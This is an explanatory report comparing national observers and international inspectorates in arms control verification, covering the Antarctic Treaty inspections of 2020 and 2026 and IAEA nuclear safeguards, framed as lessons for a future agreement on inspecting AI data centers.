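# National observers and international inspectorates in arms control verification

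## Who inspects, who reports and who judges

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test, keep or deploy. When a state accepts a limit, a rival may accept the same limit and secretly ignore it. Verification addresses that risk by gathering and judging evidence on whether states are keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting honest states demonstrate that they comply.

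Much of the evidence comes from people who visit sites, and they may work for a state or for an international body. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, a state sends its own nationals to inspect other states' stations, and these national observers report to the government that sent them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are international inspectorates, which are standing bodies whose own employees inspect sites and report to the member states. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such body between them and sent teams to each other's missile bases. When the states in an agreement inspect one another with their own personnel, as they also do in Antarctica, this is called party-on-party inspection. Drafters of an agreement on artificial intelligence will also have to choose between national and international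 inspectors for visits to data centers.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice to January 1946, when the United Nations General Assembly called for safeguards "by way of inspection" without settling where inspectors could go or what they could do there. A UN commission argued over those details until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the talks stopped. Two practices then developed side by side. In one, the IAEA, founded in 1957, developed safeguards, its checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty required every member without nuclear weapons to accept those checks on all its peaceful nuclear material.

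The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, so in 1963 they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Each could watch for those from afar with its national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods. Their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defenses, SALT I and the ABM Treaty, also relied on national technical means alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspectors. Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* describes how, under the treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons,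 had a 74-page inspection protocol.

The United Nations never chose among the arrangements described so far. In 1978 the General Assembly adopted the principle that parties should take part in verification "directly or through the United Nations system", which allows all of them.

### The steps of an inspection

Calling a whole regime "national" or "international" obscures who does what within it. An inspection consists of several tasks, and negotiators can assign each one to someone different.

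A schedule or an agreed list largely determines which sites receive routine inspections. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. The online course chapter *Verification and implementation* adds a third type, the baseline inspection, which establishes the starting inventory that inspectors check against on later visits. The power to choose sites matters because inspectors who may only visit declared sites will not find undeclared ones.

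Designation is the formal naming of a person as an inspector. Some treaties allow the inspected state to refuse a name, so an international civil servant may need that state's consent before inspecting it.

The next issue is access, which includes which rooms, records and samples inspectors can examine and how soon. An inspection thorough enough to establish whether a state is complying may also expose secrets unrelated to any violation. Negotiators have responded with managed access, a set of rules under which the inspected state can protect those secrets while still answering the inspectors' question about compliance. The INF Treaty had such rules for missile bases. Satellites do not require entry to a site, but they cannot show what is under a roof.

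After an inspection, the inspectors write a report of what they saw. Whether that amounts to a violation depends on how one reads the treaty and on what innocent explanations remain. UNIDIR treats monitoring, the collection of information, as only one part of verification, and warns that verification cannot replace measures to enforce a treaty. Judging compliance and responding to a breach are therefore separate tasks, often done by people who never saw the site.

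At the OPCW, for example, staff carry out inspections, and a 41-member Executive Council elected by the member states oversees the work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that Syria had some of its rights under the convention suspended after it used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections. The member states made that decision.

The table gives one example of each type of actor performing each task. "The parties together" includes councils that the members elect from among themselves.

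| Step | A single state | A standing body | The parties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site | An Antarctic Treaty state picks the stations it will visit | IAEA staff plan visits to nuclear sites that a state has declared | Washington and Moscow listed missile bases in a memorandum to the INF Treaty |
| Choosing the inspectors | A government names its own nationals | The OPCW assigns its employees | Several governments form a joint team |
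| Getting access | A state watches with its own satellites | The IAEA uses rights in its agreement with the inspected state | The OPCW's council can vote to stop a challenge inspection |
| Writing the report | Antarctic observers report to their government | IAEA inspectors report to their agency | Under START I, visitors and hosts signed the same report |
| Judging compliance | Each government makes up its own mind | IAEA staff draw conclusions about each state | The IAEA Board of Governors decides whether a state has breached its obligations |
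| Responding | A state leaves the treaty | Staff ask for an explanation or another visit | OPCW members suspend a state's rights |

Hardly any real regime is purely national or purely international. The IAEA comes closest to the popular idea of international inspection, yet its findings go to a governing body, the Board of Governors, whose member states have interests of their own and decide what follows. The INF Treaty used national inspectors throughout, but the two governments agreed on the list of sites and took disputes to a joint commission. When the commission could not resolve their accusations against each other, each government judged for itself, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

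### Three tests

Because these arrangements mix the tasks so freely, comparing them requires asking the same questions of each. The main questions here are whether people believe the findings, whether the inspectors can do the job, and how far states manipulate the process for their own ends.

Credibility is how far a finding should change the mind of someone who did not take part in the inspection. For example, when a government reports that its rival is following the rules, outsiders have good reason to believe the report because it does not benefit the government that made it.

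Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and then reads an inspectors' report that it is. If the inspectors would report a violation in 80% of the cases where one exists and in 40% of the cases where none does, then by Bayes' rule the outsider should raise the estimate to only about 18%. If they would raise a false alarm in only 4% of innocent cases, the same report should raise it to about 69%. The inspectors' credibility depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second. A team can therefore be expert at spotting violations and still have little credibility if everyone expects it to allege them regardless.

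Capacity means the people, money, skill, transport and legal access available for inspection. Legal access is included because even a large staff can't inspect a site it isn't allowed to enter. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility.

Politicization occurs when states' interests influence who inspects, what they inspect, what they report or what anyone concludes from it. For example, a government may reject an inspector because of the inspector's nationality. Politicization can also begin after the technical work is over. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the end of the INF Treaty that compliance disputes harden into fixed policy once they become public, and they advise states to raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence. Confidentiality reduces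 credibility, however, because outsiders cannot weigh evidence they never see.

### What treaties have provided for

The best available count of how often states have chosen each arrangement comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. A working group there, led by the peace researcher Magnus Öberg, has built a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* dates the first version to June 2024 and an enlarged one to June 2025. In April 2026, more than twenty teams spent two days online using the data to look for lessons for AI governance, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. The figures below come from short write-ups by those teams.

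Most of the 128 agreements classified in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) have no inspectors. The paper sorts them into four levels: verified compliance, state reports that nobody checks, consultation only, and none of these. Nearly 40% fall into the last level. The paper describes verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but its examples include the INF Treaty and START I, under which rival states checked each other.

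*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, classifies 99 verification mechanisms from treaties of 1959 to 2015 by who carries them out. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties, 58 (95%) are party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral treaties, 20 (53%) are party-on-party, 10 (26%) use a body that the treaty created, and 8 (21%) use an outside body that already existed.

The bilateral figure follows almost by definition. Two states that want inspections can carry them out themselves or invite a third party, and the superpowers rarely wanted a third party near their missiles. Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms leave verification to the parties, contrary to the common assumption that a treaty with many members needs an inspectorate.

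Leklem and Maheshwari interpret the same numbers in the opposite way. They stress that institutions handle 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms, compared with 4.9% of bilateral ones. They offer two reasons for the difference. Mutual inspections become hard to coordinate as membership grows, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Simple arithmetic supports the first reason, since two states make two pairings of inspector and inspected, while thirty states make 870. But nothing obliges every state to inspect every other, and the 20 multilateral party-on-party mechanisms suggest that negotiators have often found the problem manageable. The second reason is a claim about credibility, which a count of treaty provisions cannot test.

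Institutions hold 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections (69%), though they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. If each provision is a separate mechanism, about 43% of institutional mechanisms allow for a challenge, against about 5% of party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most where relations are adversarial. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that a challenge procedure is easy to add once a treaty has a permanent staff. The same team found that institutional inspectors tend to have rights over broader areas, while party-on-party inspectors look closely at particular items. In Leklem and Maheshwari's analysis, institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the party-on-party rate.

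All of these figures count provisions on paper, so a right that no state has ever used counts the same as one that inspectors use every week. The gap between provisions and their use is probably widest for challenge inspections, which, as Leklem and Maheshwari point out, tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. The figures also leave out agreements that failed, such as the comprehensive test ban that Washington and Moscow could not conclude in 1963 because of on-site inspections. A negotiator may learn more about the difficulty of inspection from that failure than from several treaties that succeeded.

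The link between the number of parties and the type of inspector does not show that either type works. Bilateral and multilateral treaties differ in the weapons they cover, the decade they were signed and how far their members trust one another, and any of these could influence both the choice of inspector and the result. The sample is also small, so adding or removing one mechanism changes a share of the multilateral mechanisms by almost three percentage points. Mechanisms from the same treaty are also hardly independent observations.

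Sources also differ on the number of agreements. Chennery and colleagues attribute the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements, Leklem and Maheshwari to 33. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, also use 31, which favors the lower number but doesn't settle the question. None of the three teams explains the difference. Totals for the whole database differ too. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, give 128 agreements for the second version, while the Arms Control Association's *A New Arms Control Tool* (2026) gives 129. These differences don't affect the percentages for inspector types, which are shares of mechanisms, and Chennery's team and Leklem and Maheshwari report exactly the same mechanism figures.

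Miars and colleagues give a better reason for caution about the labels. They scored each treaty from 0 to 100 on how much verification it provides for, using a formula that combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, how automatically inspections begin, the stages of a weapon's life covered, and provisions on national technical means. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on IAEA inspectors, scored 48.82, and the Antarctic Treaty only 17.35. Party-on-party inspection thus appears among both the high and the low scores. Part of the gap between START I and the Antarctic Treaty comes from the formula itself. The number of mechanisms is one of its two most heavily weighted items, so a long protocol earns more points than a single right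 to look anywhere.

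## The case for national observers: the Antarctic Treaty

The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rules are short, which partly explains its low score. Article VII has five paragraphs, and the first three contain most of what an inspector needs. Twelve states signed the treaty in Washington on December 1, 1959, including the United States, the Soviet Union and seven countries that claimed parts of the continent. They reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes, which rules out military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests. They also banned nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Any of the twelve could send its own observers to check on the others.

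### What the treaty allows

Only a consultative party, meaning a state that takes part in the treaty's decisions, may send observers. Article VII, reprinted in Britain's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*, requires observers to be nationals of the state that names them. That state must give their names to the other consultative parties and tell them when an appointment ends. The other parties cannot reject a name, because the article provides no procedure for objecting.

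Once named, observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". They may enter stations, examine installations and equipment, and board ships and aircraft where they load or unload people and cargo. Consultative parties may also carry out aerial observation at any time. Observers can compare what they see with the advance notice that the fifth paragraph requires every party to give of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

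Article VIII deals with a problem peculiar to disputed land. If an American observer injured someone on the Antarctic Peninsula, where the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap, each of the three could insist on trying the case, and the United States, which recognizes none of the claims, would object. The treaty therefore places observers under the jurisdiction of their own state alone. The National Academies' *Governance Structures*, a 1993 chapter on how the United States and its partners run Antarctic affairs, explains this rule as a way to reduce the risk of conflict. The rule also prevents a host government from using its courts to obstruct inspectors.

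Under Article IX, the observers' reports go to the representatives of the consultative parties, who now meet every year. The Protocol on Environmental Protection, adopted in 1991 and in force since 1998, added a right of reply. According to the text in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 14*, the inspecting state first sends its report to the state whose station it visited, which may comment. The report and any comments then go to all the parties and to the Protocol's environmental committee. The next annual meeting considers them, and after that they become public. The inspected state can dispute a report but cannot change or suppress it, and the meeting does not have to decide who is right.

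Governments have added some customs of their own. The *Antarctic Inspection Checklists*, which guide observers through a visit, include a request to mark clearly which information they observed themselves. The United States also moved almost at once to limit complete freedom of access. In 1961 U.S. State Department officials drafted rules under which American personnel would stop a foreign observer from reading papers classified Secret or Confidential, beyond what was needed to establish that they were papers. Stations were to keep as few such papers as possible. One official called this an early case of "inspection law". The rules were also an early form of managed access, although the state expecting inspectors wrote them alone.

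### Why the United States wanted its own inspectors

*Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the American delegation in October 1959, lists the terms without which the United States would not sign the treaty. The first is that Antarctica be reserved for peaceful purposes, and the second is "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica". An international team would not have met the second term unless the United States also had its own right to inspect.

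William Muntean, a former State Department official who led the American inspection of 2020, attributes the demand to the trouble the United States had when it tried to inspect jointly with other countries during the Korean War. He gives this explanation in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The precedent he has in mind is presumably the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which the armistice of July 1953 created to check that neither side was building up its forces in Korea. The US-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were neutral only in the sense that they had sent no combat troops. Each inspection team drew half its officers from each pair, so either pair could hold up an inspection or a finding.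 The UN Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of doing this in the North, and in 1956 it made the teams leave South Korea.

Three years later, American officials had good reason to avoid any team whose members could block one another, so Muntean's explanation is plausible, but the documents do not prove it. The position paper contains the demand but gives no motive and does not mention Korea. It was one of fifteen papers attached to the delegation's instructions, and the reasoning may well be in one of the others. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, defended inspection on different grounds before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1960. In the passages Muntean quotes, he presented it as protection against violations and as "a valuable source of practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection". He hoped the experience would help with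 later agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament.

Phleger's second reason was not part of the original American rationale. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), a history of the negotiations, finds that the United States at first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated project, but that various officials involved in the talks quickly became interested in using it elsewhere. Phleger also had a reason to advertise wider benefits, since he was trying to win over senators.

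Korea was probably one reason among several, since the record offers other motives unrelated to it. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes a 1959 National Security Council policy paper that opposed bringing Antarctica into the United Nations, citing fears of "political maneuvering" there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had misgivings about inviting the Soviet Union to the talks. The United States had also mounted the largest expedition ever sent to the continent, so a right that each state had to exercise with its own ships and aircraft suited it better than it suited most other states.

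Even if Muntean is entirely right, the Korean experience counts against only one kind of international inspection. The commission consisted of officers from four governments, split evenly between two hostile camps, and had no inspectors who worked only for it. American officials could reasonably conclude that they should avoid mixed teams with a built-in deadlock, but they had no evidence from Korea about whether they should also avoid a professional staff.

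The right to send national observers also helped the treaty's supporters in the United States. At the Senate hearing in June 1960, according to a New Zealand newspaper report headed *Antarctic Treaty*, several witnesses called the agreement a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, and some members of Congress wanted the United States to claim territory instead. Opponents doubted that Moscow would keep its word, and supporters could answer that Americans would be able to check for themselves. That answer would have been much weaker if the inspectors had been accountable to a committee that included Soviet officials. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21.

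### Reasons to leave inspection to states

The consultative parties make decisions together by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, an overwhelming majority wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, but the parties settled for further monitoring and for using the tools they already had, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Four months earlier, the United States had inspected Russian and Chinese stations without needing anyone's approval. If inspections also required consensus, a consultative party could veto a visit to its own station.

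If inspections required consensus, taking away the suspected party's vote would not help much. Suppose each of the other 28 consultative parties had a 97% chance of agreeing to an inspection, independently of the rest. All 28 would agree only about 43% of the time (0.97^28). If instead any party could inspect without a vote, and each of the 28 had a 3% chance of visiting a given station in a given year, the chance of at least one visit that year would be about 57% (1 − 0.97^28). Real governments do not decide independently, since allies tend to vote together and worry about the same stations, and the true annual chance of a visit is far lower. Even so, adding members tends to make an inspection less likely under a consensus rule and more likely when each member can inspect on its own.

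This argument is strongest against the kind of body the Antarctic parties would probably have created. But a treaty can let an agency's staff visit sites without asking the members each time, in which case national observers lose most of their advantage.

States can also put a unilateral right into practice quickly. The treaty took effect in June 1961 without creating an organization or a permanent secretariat, so nobody had to agree on a budget, recruit staff or choose a director before inspections could begin. New Zealand inspected two American stations in 1963, and the United States sent its first observers in January 1964. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on that inspection lists six observers and an interpreter. One group visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations, and the other visited French, New Zealand and Soviet ones. They submitted their report in May. However,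 each inspecting state has to find and pay for its own ships, aircraft and experts.

The most important advantage of national observers is that a worried state can see for itself. It chooses which station to inspect and can send people who understand the equipment in question. Its officials then hear the findings from colleagues and don't have to wonder whether another government softened the report in committee. A state with secret intelligence about a particular building can also send its own team there without telling anyone why. An international body would need at least a hint, which might expose the source.

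Defenders of national observers also expect inspectors from rival countries to search more thoroughly than neutral officials would. An inspector whose country would suffer from a violation has a strong reason to insist on seeing locked rooms.

The history only partly supports this last argument. Rivalry gives states a motive to inspect, but other policies can outweigh it. When the first American team left in 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded its members that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative, and that the United States wanted to keep it that way. He was not asking them to act as adversaries. The Soviet Union had as much reason as anyone to examine its rival's stations, but it opposed inspections everywhere in the world, and Muntean suggests in his CSIS paper that this made it reluctant to use its own right to inspect. China has carried out two inspections,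 in 1990 and 2015.

Moscow's acceptance of the treaty is still remarkable, because it resisted on-site inspection throughout the period. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, credit the treaty with opening the way for the Outer Space Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses an international inspectorate, so the precedent seems to have been for admitting foreign inspectors, whether they worked for a government or an international body. Antarctica was also an easy place to start, because a government reveals much less by opening a research hut than by opening a missile factory. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* likewise finds that regional differences limited what later negotiators could borrow.

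### The Ross Sea in 2020

In December 2019, ahead of its 2020 inspection, the United States sent the other parties the names of its team members and the agency each one worked for. It did not disclose where they were going or what they wanted to know. According to Muntean's CSIS paper, the team combined national security officials from the State Department and the Coast Guard with specialists in polar science and the environment from two other agencies. Before leaving, they all studied the sites using public sources and the Electronic Information Exchange System, the online database where parties file their advance notices.

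About 36 hours before the team reached its first stop, it told three stations that it was coming. The treaty does not require this notice, which Muntean calls a customary courtesy that spares scientists a disruption and lowers the risk of an accident on the way. In 36 hours, station staff could hide a crate of rifles or lock away some papers, but they could not dismantle a radar dome or a runway. The notice therefore weakens the search for small, portable things far more than the search for installations.

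The team visited five places along the Ross Sea: South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway Italy was building nearby, a station China was building on Inexpressible Island, and a protected natural area. The Americans went without informing New Zealand, which claims this part of the continent, partly to make a point about territorial claims. HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* reported that inspections also serve to emphasize that all of Antarctica is open to interested countries despite those claims.

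Several of the reasons for choosing these sites had nothing to do with weapons. The largest American station, McMurdo, is about 200 miles away, and planes that cannot land there in bad weather have to fly back to New Zealand. The Italian runway might give them an alternative. American officials also worried that a neighboring station would need McMurdo's help in an emergency and drain its supplies. A state that does its own inspections will look into whatever concerns it, not only treaty compliance.

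Every station gave the team full access. The inspectors found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. They found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty permits if they support research or do other peaceful work. The report concluded that there were no violations of the rules on peaceful use. Its main concern was emergencies, and it advised the Chinese station to communicate more with its Italian and South Korean neighbors. It also urged China to submit the final environmental evaluation required by the Protocol. China did so in October 2021, but it was already obliged to, so the report's influence is hard to judge. The United States shared the report with the other parties and the public.

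The result at Inexpressible Island is the most informative for an outsider, because American officials cleared a Chinese station of suspicion even though they had no interest in doing so. The Australian Antarctic Program lists an Australian inspection of the same site on January 5, 2020, a few weeks before the Americans arrived. The two countries are close allies, so their inspections are not fully independent, but the treaty does let one state repeat another's inspection, since any consultative party may inspect. The findings at the South Korean and Italian stations are less informative because those countries are American allies too.

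However, the station was still under construction when the team cleared it in early 2020. China opened the station, now called Qinling, in February 2024. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a warning that Qinling's satellite ground station could collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand and data on rocket launches there. A visit four years before the station opened could not settle that question about its equipment. An inspection establishes only what was in a place on one day, so the right to return at any time is useful only if observers use it.

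### The Larsemann Hills in 2026

The next American inspection came six years later. On January 22, 2026, the State Department announced that US officials had visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the opposite side of the continent from the Ross Sea. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* describes the four countries' stations there, Zhongshan (China), Progress II (Russia), Bharati (India) and Law (Australia), as close together. One expedition could therefore cover two rivals, an ally and a country that is neither.

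The department said the visit was meant to check compliance with the treaty system, including the bans on military activity and mining. Muntean (2026) adds in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* that the government wanted answers about possible threats to its own security. The newsletter China Decoded links the visit more specifically to American nervousness about Chinese expansion, and the Soufan Center relays a report that Zhongshan can act as a reference station for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation network.

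That worry reflects a limit on what any inspector can learn. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known position, which lets a navigation system correct its errors. The same correction can guide a fishing boat or a missile. An observer can photograph the antenna and record its model, but can't tell from the equipment who uses the data on another continent. Critics of the treaty often make this complaint about dual-use technology, meaning equipment with both civilian and military applications. Press and McGee acknowledge it without taking a side. Replacing American observers with international ones would not solve the problem, because the equipment would still have both uses and the rule would still depend on its purpose.

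Muntean calls the 2026 inspection unannounced and a surprise, but the stations may still have had some warning. He used the same words for the 2020 inspection, when the stations had a day and a half to prepare. Press and McGee confirm that most inspected sites get some notice, for safety reasons.

The consultative parties received the American report at Hiroshima in May 2026. The communiqué records that they welcomed it but gives no findings. China, India and Russia are all consultative parties, and they were at a meeting where the parties thanked a rival for inspecting them. This indicates that inspection remains acceptable to these governments even when relations among them are bad. The welcome is not evidence that the four stations were free of violations, and a government can welcome a report while disagreeing with parts of it.

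Muntean concludes more broadly that the inspection demonstrates significant benefits in oversight and deterrence. It clearly provided oversight, since officials went and looked. But deterrence would mean that a state gave up a forbidden project because it feared an inspection, and a completed inspection cannot establish that. Antarctica may have stayed free of military bases because of the observers, or because few states wanted one there.

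The consultative meetings take place behind closed doors, but outsiders can now follow the diplomacy sooner than they used to. Walters (2026) reported in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the minutes from Hiroshima came out less than a month after the meeting, possibly a record. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pressed for more openness.

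### The parties that may not inspect

Only 29 of the treaty's 58 parties are consultative. The other 29 have promised to keep the same rules but may not name observers. Their specialists cannot serve as observers for a friendly state either, because observers must be nationals of the state that names them. A critic can fairly question whether the arrangement is mutual when half the parties cannot send observers.

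The usual defense of limiting the right to inspect to 29 states is that those states are active in Antarctica. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* explains, a party gains a say in decisions by "conducting substantial scientific research activity". A state without a station or a polar ship has little for others to inspect and would struggle to reach anyone else's station. It also benefits from inspections that others pay for, since Article 14 makes the reports public. The 29 states include rivals such as the United States, Russia, China and India, as well as Britain and Argentina, which claim some of the same land, so a false report would face scrutiny from governments with strong reasons to contradict it.

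This defense works less well for Belarus than for a state with no presence on the continent. Australian observers inspected Belarus's Mountain Evening station on January 27, 2020, but Belarus has no right to inspect an Australian station in return. At Hiroshima, Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all asked to become consultative parties, and none got the necessary consensus. A single objection can therefore keep a state from ever gaining the right to inspect, even though no vote can block an inspection itself. A government that wants to avoid Canadian or Belarusian observers can lawfully do so years in advance by objecting to those states' consultative status, without mentioning inspections.

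The unfairness, however, comes from the rule for admission, which national inspection does not need. A new treaty could give every party the right to send observers on the day it joins. The same twenty-nine states would probably still do most of the inspecting in Antarctica, because inspectors also need transport such as icebreakers, but the others could join a partner's team or charter a plane.

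The drafters had a reason for restricting who could appoint observers, and any such treaty would have to address it. American officials in 1959 wanted to keep out countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica", and the State Department's position paper made this a firm condition. The final treaty instead lets such countries join and withholds only the vote and the right to appoint observers. If every party could inspect, some would do so mainly to embarrass an opponent, and inspected states might respond by demanding the power to reject observers or delay visits. The complete freedom of access in Article VII may have been acceptable partly because so few governments could use it.

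## The case for a standing inspectorate: the IAEA and the OPCW

The owner of a uranium fuel plant or a chemical works has far more to hide than the operator of an Antarctic station, because competitors would like to see the plant's processes and a military site may be next door. Governments that would never give a rival's officials complete freedom of access to such places have for decades admitted inspectors from two international bodies, the IAEA in Vienna and the OPCW in The Hague. In return, these governments obtained written limits on which inspectors may come, how often, and what they may see.

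The inspectors are citizens of member states, as Antarctic observers are, but they work for the organization. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW, has nearly the same rule in Article VIII. A Canadian who finds a discrepancy at a Japanese plant while working for the IAEA must report it to the agency and may not pass it to the Canadian government. Nobody can guarantee that every inspector obeys, but the organization controls their pay and promotion, as a government does for its national observers.

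### A nuclear plant from declaration to conclusion

Joining the IAEA does not by itself expose a state to inspection. According to an IAEA study from about 1989, the agency can apply safeguards in a state only with that state's consent, recorded in an agreement between the two. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have promised to conclude such an agreement, and they use a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Safeguards under this text aim to detect in time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that the agency can raise the alarm when a state cannot explain where its material went, even if inspectors have not found a bomb.

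Before an inspector can visit, the Director General sends the state the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The state has 30 days to reply, and the agency may designate only people the state has accepted. The state can later withdraw its acceptance without giving a reason, and the agency then has to propose someone else. If a state refuses so often that it impedes inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

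Take a plant that turns uranium enriched to 4% into fuel for power stations. Before any uranium arrives, the state sends the IAEA the plant's design, including its purpose, capacity, layout and the route the material will follow. If the state considers a drawing especially sensitive, agency staff have to read it at the plant and leave it there. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The staff then divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where they can measure everything that enters or leaves, and choose the strategic points where inspectors will work. The state can ask for a separate zone around a commercially sensitive step, so inspectors can measure what goes in and out without watching the process.

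Once the plant is running, the operator records every batch of uranium, and the state reports each month's changes in the stock within 30 days of the end of that month. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, measure the material themselves, obtain samples and check the operator's instruments. They give a week's notice before visiting a plant of this kind, and at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The agency can also make some randomly chosen visits without notice.

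The agreement caps the time inspectors may spend on routine visits. For this type of plant, the limit is 100 + 0.4E person-days a year, where E is the mass of uranium in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A plant that handles 500 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4% has an E of 800 (500,000 × 0.04²) and a limit of 420 person-days. The limit for a power reactor is 50. For a plutonium plant above a small minimum size, the limit is at least 450, because a state could turn plutonium into a weapon much sooner than low-enriched uranium.

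From time to time the operator counts everything in the plant, and the agency compares the result with the books:

*Book inventory = opening stock + receipts − shipments*

*Material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory*

Suppose the plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 500 and ships 490, so its books show 110 tonnes. If the count finds 109.8 tonnes, 200 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference may be due to theft, dust in the pipes or small errors in thousands of weighings. The agency therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the missing amount.

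Those limits can be wide. Suppose the errors in this plant's balance have a standard deviation of 0.3% of the yearly flow, or 1,500 kilograms. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. This plant's uranium contains that much in 1,875 kilograms. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no uranium is missing, it must set the alarm at an apparent loss of about 2,470 kilograms. The theft of a significant quantity would then trigger the alarm only about 35% of the time. By the test of credibility used earlier, the alarm has a ratio of 7, because it is seven times as likely after such a theft as when nothing is missing. That makes it useful evidence, but far from proof.

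Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure material repeatedly. An inspector can measure a cylinder of uranium once and put a numbered seal on it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody needs to measure the contents again. Cameras can record whether anyone moved a container between visits. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency needs the state's agreement to install them.

After each physical inventory, the agency tells the state its conclusions about each material balance area. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a state evaluation group drawn from the safeguards department also assesses all the relevant information about the country as a whole and plans the year's work there. The agency then publishes its conclusions for all states in a yearly statement. If staff cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful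 use, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council after giving it every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

### What the state has not declared

A material balance cannot reveal a plant that the state never declared. During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only the agreed strategic points and examine only the agreed records, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency has several ways to look beyond those points and records.

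INFCIRC/153 already allowed special inspections. If the IAEA considers a state's information and explanations inadequate, it can ask to see additional places. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to enter. If the two cannot agree, the Board can demand access without delay, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

North Korea tested these rules in 1992 and 1993. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the matter to the Security Council. The inspectors had used laboratory analysis to uncover a false declaration less than a year after North Korea let them in. They never learned how much plutonium existed, because the state could still keep them out of the sites they needed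 to inspect.

During the 1990s the agency also began taking environmental samples. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows what people have been doing with the material. If a plant's owner has declared enrichment to 4%, particles enriched to 60% need an explanation, even if someone removed the uranium itself months ago.

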